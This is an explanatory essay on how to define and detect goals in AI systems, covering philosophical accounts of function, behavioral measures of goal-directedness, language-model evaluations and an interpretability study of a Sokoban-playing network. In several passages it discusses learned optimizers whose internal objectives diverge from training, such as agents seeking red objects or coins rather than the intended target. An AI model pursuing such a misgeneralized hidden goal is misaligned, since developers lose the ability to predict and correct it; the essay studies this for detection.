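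The theorem connects the second and third conditions, since an agent that succeeds after enough kinds of change must in some sense have information about the effects of its actions. This sense is weak because the theorem doesn't show how the agent stores the information, or whether it has an internal model that anyone could find. The theorem also assumes the experimenter already knows the agent's objective, so experimenters can't use it to discover one. Without further assumptions, many combinations of a goal and a model of the world fit the same behavior.

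### Functions and learning histories

When a heater fails to warm a room, the people in it are uncomfortable, but it isn't clear that anything has gone wrong by the thermostat's own standard. One possible source of such a standard is a system's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which an item's function is, roughly, what natural selection or a similar process selected items of that type to do. On these theories, a pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is too damaged to do so. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) argues that accounts of function that ignore history can't deal properly with items that are unable to do what they are for.

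Not every history of this sort produces a function. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X results in Z and X is there because it results in Z. But suppose a man grips a pole and the electric current running through him prevents him from letting go. His grip conducts the current and persists because it conducts the current, so by Wright's definition, conducting electricity is the grip's function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright later acknowledged this problem and added that the effect must be beneficial in a suitable sense. Other philosophers require a process of selection.

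Having a function is also not enough for having a goal. A heart can fail at pumping blood, but it isn't an agent. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning makes the difference. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, summarizes Dretske's conditions for a behavior to be an action:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the behavior when it is in that state.
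3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three conditions. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and pecking in that state leads to food, so the bird comes to peck at red pellets in particular.

Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. One reply is that without the learning requirement, simple plants and devices would be agents. The scarlet gilia, for example, changes flower color at the height of summer, so it must have an internal state that tracks the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying but accepts the requirement for the sake of argument, and raises a different problem. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training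 connected that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

Butlin's solution is to require a particular kind of learning. In supervised learning, which produced AlexNet, the training algorithm compares each output with the correct answer, and no output affects the next input. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. It can therefore learn to take an action because of what that action makes possible later. On this account, a system has goals only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that is sensitive to how its outputs affect later situations and that promotes some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

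Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows how this sensitivity can arise without planning. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a door leads to a room where pulling a lever earns 10 points, while a button outside the door earns 5 and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and each update removes the whole error. The first time the system opens the door and pulls the lever, its estimate for the lever rises to 10, but opening the door still seems worthless. The next time it opens the door, that estimate rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. From then on, it prefers the door to the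 button, although the door itself earns nothing.

On Butlin's account, a route planner that relies on a map from its programmers has no goals, however far it looks ahead, because it hasn't learned. A chess engine that uses only a hand-written search and scoring rule has no goals for the same reason, but one that learned to play through reinforcement learning does. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word isn't an agent, because its outputs during training don't affect its later inputs. This reason doesn't apply to current chat assistants in general, because developers also use reinforcement learning to improve them at tasks such as mathematics and coding. In that training, each word the model writes in a long solution becomes part of its input, and a reward for the final answer can favor words that help the model write later ones.

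The account also implies that the attention layers trained on regression have no goals, because their training was supervised. Putting such a layer inside a reinforcement learning agent wouldn't make squared error a goal, since Butlin attributes goals to whole systems, not to their parts.

The main objection to grounding goals in history is that two identical systems can have different histories. Someone could record what a reinforcement learning agent does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. On Butlin's account, the copy isn't an agent. Butlin accepts this, and also accepts that a perfect replica of a person that formed by chance in a swamp wouldn't immediately be an agent. Both conclusions make sense if a goal is supposed to explain why a system came to act as it does, but they are harder to accept if a goal is supposed to help predict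 what the system will do next, because the original and the copy will do the same thing.

Another common objection, which PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls the main one, is that history doesn't determine exactly what a function is. Hubinger and colleagues' imagined agent trained in mazes where every door was red. Reaching doors earned the reward, so history might make reaching doors its goal. If it then heads for red objects instead of doors in a new maze, it fails at that goal. But detecting red helped it succeed in training, so someone could also say that training selected it for reaching red things. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan replies that such uncertainty is real but local, and that most of nature's purposes are determinate within fairly narrow limits. Even if that is right about animals, training environments can be so uniform that very different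 goals fit the same training history.

Hubinger and colleagues would look inside the agent to see which objective it uses. If that objective is to reach red things, the agent in the new maze achieves its own goal but fails at the task its developers trained it for. Historical accounts can describe the same agent as malfunctioning. The internal objective is more useful for predicting where the agent will go.

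### Whether a goal requires search

Hubinger and colleagues left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the behavior they worried about, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is either.

A program can behave harmfully without doing any search. Suppose a program learns to land a spacecraft in a simulation where every landing pad is red. It could follow three rules: if red ground is to the left, run the left engine at 45% and the right at 50%; if red ground is to the right, swap the two settings; and if red ground is directly below, run both at 35%. The program never compares options or calculates a score, but if a crater is red and the real pad is blue, it steers competently into the crater.

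We would naturally say that the program has the wrong goal, but we could equally say that it has the right goal and a false belief about what a landing pad looks like. The program is similar to a thermostat in how it meets the five conditions. It affects an outcome in the world and corrects for drift, but it would fail if someone swapped the connections to its engines.

A common reply is that programs like this can't become capable enough to do serious harm, because fixed rules fail in situations nobody prepared them for. The rules could call more powerful subroutines, including one that searches for the fastest route to Paris, and the mistake would still be in the rules that determine when to run that search. But much of the system's competence would then come from search.

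Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's shortform* that useful superhuman abilities require a kind of goal-directedness. To overcome new obstacles, an algorithm must have some model of why its actions lead to certain outcomes, and must choose actions because of the outcome it is meant to reach. This is a strong argument for the second condition, but such a model doesn't have to involve search. A missile can calculate its course from a formula, and Q-learning stores information about consequences without looking ahead when it acts. Trees overcome severe damage without any such model, but the damage isn't a new obstacle for natural selection, because their ancestors survived similar damage for millions of years.

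*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* questions whether training would produce search even where search would work. It argues that search, even if it is a short way to encode complicated behavior, uses computation and memory that a network could spend on a better direct policy, and that gradient descent doesn't favor short programs strongly enough to make up for this. The essay leaves open whether training produces control or other goal-directed behavior. If it does, researchers who look only for search inside networks could miss systems that have goals.

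There are also clear cases of search without a goal. Translation programs often use beam search, which builds several candidate sentences word by word, compares their probabilities and outputs the best one. Such a program fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, but Butlin points out that it doesn't choose a sentence for its effect on anything that comes afterward. A language model might similarly learn to consider how a text could continue, and if it did so only to predict the next word more accurately, it still wouldn't be an agent. Hubinger and colleagues seem to recognize that search isn't all that matters, since they are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world.

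Butlin also imagines a chatbot that uses a language model to predict how a user would respond to each possible reply. If the chatbot can score the conversations that might follow and use the scores to choose its reply, it is acting for the sake of later effects. The same language model could be used on its own just to predict text. If one of its attention layers matched a step of gradient descent on squared error, the equivalence claim would be true in both systems, but only the chatbot would be choosing its words for their later effects.

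## Defining goals by behavior

The chatbot and the text predictor can share a layer but behave differently. On one influential view, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it predicts its behavior well, so showing that its computation is equivalent to optimization is neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing a goal to it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting a system. One is the physical stance, which means predicting what the system will do from its construction and the laws of physics. Another is the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent that will do whatever its beliefs and desires recommend. Dennett, whom List quotes, counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system by definition. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives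 the example of a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. That description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whatever goes on in a bear's brain. Levine thinks the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. For example, an operator whose agent books the wrong flight will ask what it was trying to do.

Dennett's criterion doesn't specify how well the attribution must predict, or what it has to beat. Several groups of researchers have proposed formal answers.

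### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between two kinds of description. A device description maps what the system has just sensed and done to what it will do next. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will do whatever best achieves it, with occasional mistakes. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

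P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed behavior, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

A falling stone is a device. Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola, and saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the room is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the room near the setting". AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, includes a network that plays at a high level without looking ahead. A device description of this network would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short. The network does no search, so it isn't an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the intentional stance suits it very well.

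The researchers tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device descriptions predicted each move from the previous move and whatever was directly ahead. The first time a combination of these came up, each of the four possible moves had a probability of 1/4. If the triangle always made the same move after that combination, the probability of that move rose to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. The agent descriptions took one of the balloons as the goal and gave higher probability to moves along a shortest path to it.

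When the triangle ran in circles, the same few combinations kept coming up, and the device descriptions were overwhelmingly more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions were about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions. The agent descriptions were also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because the triangle was unlikely to get there by accident.

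In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. The agent descriptions were much more probable than the alternatives if they allowed for a change of goal, but less probable if they didn't. The result therefore depends on what the observer counts as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

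### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out two weaknesses in this method. If a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, no description of its behavior can be shorter than the choice. The method also considers only what the system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as an agent that wants to stop the water.

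"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock in a pipe fails this test because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, these numbers swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left. The numbers also swap if the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If the experimenter does both,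 the mouse should go right again.

The test can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. The mouse responds to the ice because where it ends up affects whether it gets the cheese. Suppose the experimenter breaks that link by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. A mouse that wants only cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice. If the mouse still responds, it wants to be on a particular square.

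By this definition a thermostat isn't an agent, because it won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler. Similarly, a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its weights are fixed, but the training process is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

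A network with fixed weights can still adapt to a change that shows up in its input, as a chat assistant might when a user mentions that two buttons have swapped functions. The regression networks can adapt only to a limited extent. Their predictions change if their examples come from a line with a different slope. But if researchers began to reward the worst possible predictions, the networks' predictions would stay the same, because nothing in their input would reflect the change.

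The definition can also give different answers for a whole system and its parts. In a common design for reinforcement learning, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action would bring, and another, the actor, takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's objective is to minimize the squared error of its prediction. Someone who modeled only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, but it clearly is if the actor and critic count as one agent.

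### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

The assumption has to make predictions about clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. For each level of success that is possible, the researchers therefore take the most random behavior that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the pursuit of that utility. For a single decision, these behaviors have the form

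p(d | s) = exp(βU(d, s)) / Σ exp(βU(d′, s))

Here s is what the system observes, d is its choice, U is the expected utility of that choice, and the sum covers all the options d′. The number β sets how reliably the better options win. At β = 0 the choice is random, and for very large β it is nearly always the best one. The score is

MEG = max over β of E[log p(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where E is an average over the system's actual behavior and n is the number of options. For a series of decisions, the score adds up these terms.

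In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can see which side it is on goes toward it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8 for going toward the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each move a probability of 1/2 yields log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

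A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β = −log 2 predicts it equally well. MacDermott and colleagues argue that this fits the score's purpose of measuring how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident. A mouse can't reliably miss the cheese without responding to where it is. They add that anyone who disagrees can give a negative score to behavior that does worse than chance.

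The score would be uninformative if the utility could depend on the system's own actions, since some utility function rewards whatever the system does. Researchers who use MEG avoid this by choosing in advance which variables the utility may depend on and leaving out the system's actions. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or be indifferent. Penalizing complicated utility functions also avoids the problem.

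The choice of variables can also hide a goal. Suppose we record only which square the mouse ends up on. A mouse that always goes to the cheese ends up on the left square half the time and the right square the other half. Assuming that it prefers one square predicts this no better than guessing, so its score drops from 0.69 to 0, although the mouse hasn't changed. The researchers therefore interpret the score as the evidence of a goal that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

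They tried the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a target without falling off a cliff. The score fell toward zero as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, since hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they searched for the utility function that best fit the agent's behavior, the score stayed high even as the target grew. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so it looked as though it wanted to reach only that part.

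MEG is worse than Kenton and colleagues' test at separating ends from means. If a system influences a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one. An agent directed at next week's results, which it can influence only through tomorrow's, will therefore also appear to be directed at tomorrow's.

### Scoring a network that fits lines

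We can use MEG to ask whether a network that does in-context regression has a goal. MEG needs a finite list of options, so suppose the network receives some known points and a new x, and answers by choosing one of ten rounded values. The table gives the network's MEG score for four choices of what the utility may depend on.

| What the utility may depend on | Score |
|---|---|
| Squared error on the known points | 0 |
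| Squared error on the new point | Up to log 10, or about 2.3 |
| The input and the network's own answer | About 2.3 for any deterministic network |
| Temperature of a room whose heater follows the answer | Probably low |

The objective in the equivalence claims is the squared error on the known points. The network scores zero for this objective because its answer doesn't change the known points or how well any line fits them, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a utility it can't affect. But an observer could instead treat each layer's internal updates as the choices and the errors that remain inside the network as the outcome. The score could then be high, because the updates affect those errors. In the heater example, the network's answers affect the room but still follow the points in its input, whatever the room needs.

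MEG assigns the same score to all networks that give the same answers, even if one takes gradient steps, another calculates the best line directly, and a third looks up the answer in a giant table. Someone who defines goals by behavior will think this is correct.

The second row raises a different problem. A calculator that always gives the right sum also gets the maximum score for accuracy, but hardly anyone thinks calculators have goals. MEG can't exclude the calculator because it compares the goal's predictions only with random guessing. Orseau and colleagues' method compares them with those of a mechanical description, and the rules of arithmetic predict a calculator's answers just as well as a desire to be right does.

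### Language models

A system can fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full ability − random)

Each term is an average result. Suppose towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and a model that fully used its abilities would average 18 cm. If the model's towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3.

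In one of their tasks, a model had to choose two blocks that would make the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers that a model with those errors would build if it always picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. In other tasks, the model had to split blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random Wikipedia passages as a distraction.

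Most of the eight models tested in early 2025, all of them now old, didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

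The method assumes that small tasks require less motivation than large ones, and it covers only the goal in the prompt. A model with a low score may be pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short, as its developers trained it to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also tests ability separately and adds probes of the model's internal activity.

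*Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for values that no prompt specifies. It elicits a model's preferences, computes utilities that fit them, and checks whether those utilities behave as expected utility theory requires. It concludes that language models have coherent value systems that emerge in training and are not merely biases repeated from the data.

The claim that a model's choices are coherent is substantial because it could be false. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of utilities to the three options fits its preferences.

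There are reasons to doubt that this shows language models have goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work for the claim that current agents don't satisfy the consistency conditions in coherence theorems. List discusses the objection that a language model may respond inconsistently to different users or prompts, so its answers may not reflect stable internal states. He endorses the reply that stable states could help a model predict text, so whether a model has them is largely an empirical question.

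A language model's answers to questions about its preferences are only text, even when they are perfectly consistent. MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward its own output. The utilities fitted to these answers are stronger evidence of goals the better they predict what the model does during a task when nobody has asked what it prefers.

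### Goals that come apart in new situations

Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to instill. Hubinger and colleagues' agent, which learned to seek red things instead of doors, is an imagined case. Levine cites real experiments by Langosco and colleagues as evidence that an agent trained to maximize a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal. In one, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

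An example using MEG shows how such a test works. Suppose a mouse learned to find cheese that was always under a lamp. Because it always goes there, it scores 0.69 for both cheese and lamps. The experimenter then places the cheese and the lamp independently, each on a random side. If the mouse always goes to the lamp, it still scores 0.69 for lamps. But it now finds the cheese only half the time, so its score for cheese drops to 0.

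A less careful test could miss this. If the experimenter always puts the lamp and the cheese on opposite sides, a mouse that goes to the lamp never gets the cheese. MEG treats avoiding something the same as seeking it, so the mouse again scores 0.69 for both.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a system's true goals will keep predicting its behavior when conditions change, unlike spurious goals, which will predict it only in the conditions where they were measured. Scores from a single set of conditions can also mislead because two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

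### What past behavior can't settle

A system's behavior also depends on its beliefs, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* calculates how much an observer who doesn't know those beliefs can infer from past behavior. It assumes that the observer does know what the system maximizes, that the system chooses optimally given its beliefs, and that those beliefs correctly predict the effects of its actions in the conditions observed so far.

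In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Patients come in five equally common kinds, two of which have good blood pressure. A helps two kinds of patients and B helps three, so the system prescribes B. Its owners then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The paper describes two models of the world that match on everything observed so far but differ on these patients.

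| Treatment | Patients helped so far | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| B | 3 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

A system with the first model would keep prescribing B, and one with the second would switch to A. A system's past behavior does not show which of the two models it has.

The researchers prove exactly when an observer can rule out an option. Here, the patients who already had good blood pressure show what the treatments do at good blood pressure, but the other three-fifths of patients don't. In the worst case for B, with the drug, A would help all of the others and B would help none. The patients with good blood pressure whom B helps make up two-fifths of all patients, and those whom A helps make up one-fifth. So B's smallest possible advantage is 2/5 − 1/5 − 3/5 = −2/5. Because this is negative, the observer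 can't rule out that the system would choose A.

Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 patients already had good blood pressure, and that B helps 80 of those 90 and A helps 10 of them. B's advantage is then at least 80 − 10 − 10 = 60 patients in 100, and the observer can be sure the system won't choose A. Past behavior is therefore more informative when the new conditions were already common.

The paper also shows that behavior alone isn't enough to tell whether a system believes its decisions are fair or harmful. These limits apply to an observer who only watches. Someone who can safely test the system on patients who take the drug will find out what the system does, but some situations are too dangerous to stage.

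### Whether there is anything objective to measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard reach the more radical conclusion that these measures don't track an objective property of the system. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering at random both score zero. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, its movements can't show whether it wanted that. These cases are less damaging if the score measures evidence, because an experimenter can get more evidence by putting cheese in the grid.

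It is harder to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can distinguish between any two of these by offering the right alternatives, but there will always be other candidates. The grid with the cliff had this problem, since an agent with a large target looked like an agent with a small one. The remaining candidates make the same predictions about every situation tested so far, so the uncertainty matters only for new situations, but those may be the dangerous ones.

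The example with two mice raises a practical difficulty. If a mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be trying to mislead its rival, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This could make it very hard to measure the goals of AI agents that cooperate or compete, but it doesn't show that they have no goals.

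Rajcic and Søgaard are also skeptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, because many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal. But they tested only the raw weights of networks that sort points into classes and hardly have goals in any ordinary sense. Running each network on data from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned.

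They accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. One can go further and deny that a measure is subjective just because it depends on a choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own method depends on this choice. If the cheese isn't among the variables, the method will identify the mouse's goal as its position. They compare a choice of variables to a frame for modeling the system. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once people agree on the frame, they can be right or wrong about how fast something is moving.

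Dennett holds that the success of intentional explanations is what makes a system an agent. List treats that success only as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. If List is right, other evidence can count too, including evidence about how the system works. An equivalence claim could then support or undermine a goal attribution, though it can't replace one.

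### What capable behavior implies about internals

Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers a causal model from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that accepts goals with several steps, such as reaching one state and then another, in an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules. Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its choices determine the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

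√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. An experimenter could ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times and to bet, with its first move, on whether the door will open more than 60 times. A competent agent bets on the more likely outcome. If the experimenter repeats this with thresholds other than 60, the threshold at which the agent switches its bet gives an estimate of the probability, implied by its behavior, that the lever opens the door.

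If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, its behavior on goals with 101 steps determines P to within about 0.07, and its behavior on goals with 10,001 steps determines P to within about 0.007. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, its behavior on goals with 10,001 steps still determines P to within about 0.02. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't fully observe their environment.

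The researchers also prove that no such model can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its next action. The regression networks give a single answer to each problem, with no later steps, so the theorem doesn't imply that they contain a model of anything their answers affect.

For agents that do pursue long goals, the result avoids the problem of mappings flexible enough to fit almost any network, because Richens and colleagues' procedure is the same for every agent and uses only the agent's choices as input.

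Like Richens and Everitt's theorem, this one requires the experimenter to know the agent's goal, and it does not show how the agent stores the model or whether the agent uses it to plan. A giant table with a good move for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions. Its entries would together contain an accurate model of the environment, but an agent using the table would choose each move by looking up a single entry.

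## Networks in which plans have been found

A planner and a giant table of good moves can make all the same choices, so telling them apart requires looking inside them. Some of the most detailed work of this kind is on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

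Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how this network chooses its moves. The network was trained by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. Nobody programmed the rules of the game into the network or gave it a procedure for planning.

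The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries an internal state from one move to the next. The state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times.

Earlier studies had found signs of planning. The 2019 study that introduced this type of network gave it extra time by feeding it the opening position ten times, which raised its solve rate by 4.7%. Later work found that the network often pauses for a few steps before acting. Extra time would help a planner, but it might also help a network that was just slow to process the picture. Probes provided more direct evidence, because they could be used to predict the network's future moves from its internal state.

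### A plan laid out on the board

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the network's plan directly from its channels, without probes. In many channels, a high value on a square means that if a box is on that square, the network will push it in a particular direction. If the network is going to push a box down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two. Other channels store the player's own route in the same way. Some channels mainly cover the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps away. These separate time ranges let the network store a plan in which two boxes cross the same square at different times and in different directions.

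To test whether the network relies on these 59 path channels, the researchers set the channels' stored values to zero and recomputed them from a single observation. This removed anything the channels had built up over several steps, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

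The researchers also edited the plan to see whether the network would follow the edits. Over 10,000 moves, changing the box and player channels made the network take a different move that they had chosen 88.1% of the time. Changing the player channels alone worked only 53.2% of the time, at least partly because those channels don't matter while the player is pushing a box.

The same edits succeeded less often when made with probes from earlier work, 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the player. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, those probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Such channels help a probe predict the next moves, but editing them doesn't change what the network does.

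### How the network builds the plan

The network computes each square's new value from the squares around it, using small grids of weights called kernels. Some kernels copy activity in a "right" channel one square to the right, and others copy it one square to the left. Suppose a box is on square 1 of an otherwise empty row and the target is on square 6. The "right" channel becomes active on square 1, where the box is, and on square 5, because a push to the right from there would put a box on the target. Activity then spreads forward to squares 2 and 3 and backward to square 4, where the two halves of the route meet. In effect, these kernels encode the rule that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right.

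Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so the network turns mainly when it can't go straight. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes. When they deleted the kernels that carry the suppression, both routes stayed active.

Walls put negative numbers into the path channels, and the kernels that extend a route also carry these numbers back along it. In one level, the route growing back from the target went straight past a junction, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative numbers then spread back and weakened the route, and a route that turned at the junction replaced it and led to the solution. Making the negative numbers at the wall positive caused the network to keep the bad route and draw its plan through the wall. Across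 512 levels, the same change stopped the network from abandoning a route in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers repair a failure. The network could solve one kind of level on a 20-by-20 grid but not on a 40-by-40 grid, because activity faded as routes got longer. A simplified calculation shows why stronger kernels would help. If each extension keeps 80% of the activity, only about 0.1% is left after 30 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises that 80% to 96%, which leaves 29% after the same distance. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so activity grows with distance, and activity along bad routes may never fade.

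Strengthening the kernels that maintain the internal state did let the network solve the 40-by-40 level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a network strengthened by 1.4 stuck in a loop on such a level. Either way, this is good evidence for the account of the mechanism, since the researchers hadn't used large levels to develop it. But the network didn't strengthen its own kernels when its plans faded. The researchers had to do it, just as someone had to shorten the line-fitting program's step to stop it from overshooting.

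### From a plan to a goal

The evidence that the network represents a plan is strong. The path channels meet the strictest of the five grades of equivalence, because changing them changes the network's moves in the way the account predicts.

The case for search is also good, though less complete. Taufeeque and colleagues list four things a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of what actions do, a way to choose which options to explore, and a way to choose between the resulting plans. The network has at least a rough version of each. However, it grows pieces of routes in parallel, and these compete square by square, whereas a textbook search would generate whole plans and score them.

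Whether the network represents an objective is harder to decide. Because every move loses 0.1 points in training, someone who watched it play would probably conclude that it prefers short routes. This preference comes from how the search runs, not from a score that the network compares. The researchers tested this by writing two unfinished routes into its internal state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter one. So it takes whichever route connects more strongly, which is normally the shorter one because routes grow by one square at a time.

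Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They treat the activity in the path channels as a learned value function, an estimate of how good each move is, and point out that it differs harmlessly from the training reward. By contrast, they don't consider the attention networks that fit lines to be agentic. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the claim depends on whether numbers that rank moves locally count as an explicitly represented objective. The network has channels that mark the targets, which is part of an objective, but nobody has found a place where it scores a finished plan.

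It is easier to defend the claim that the network has the goal of getting boxes onto targets, at least within the game. The network represents what its pushes do, finds another route when one is blocked, and learned from rewards that depended on later moves. The mechanism also appears to be a stable result of this training, since the researchers found the same main structures in four separately trained networks. However, they couldn't label 21 of the channels or explain when the network switches from one box to another, and moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

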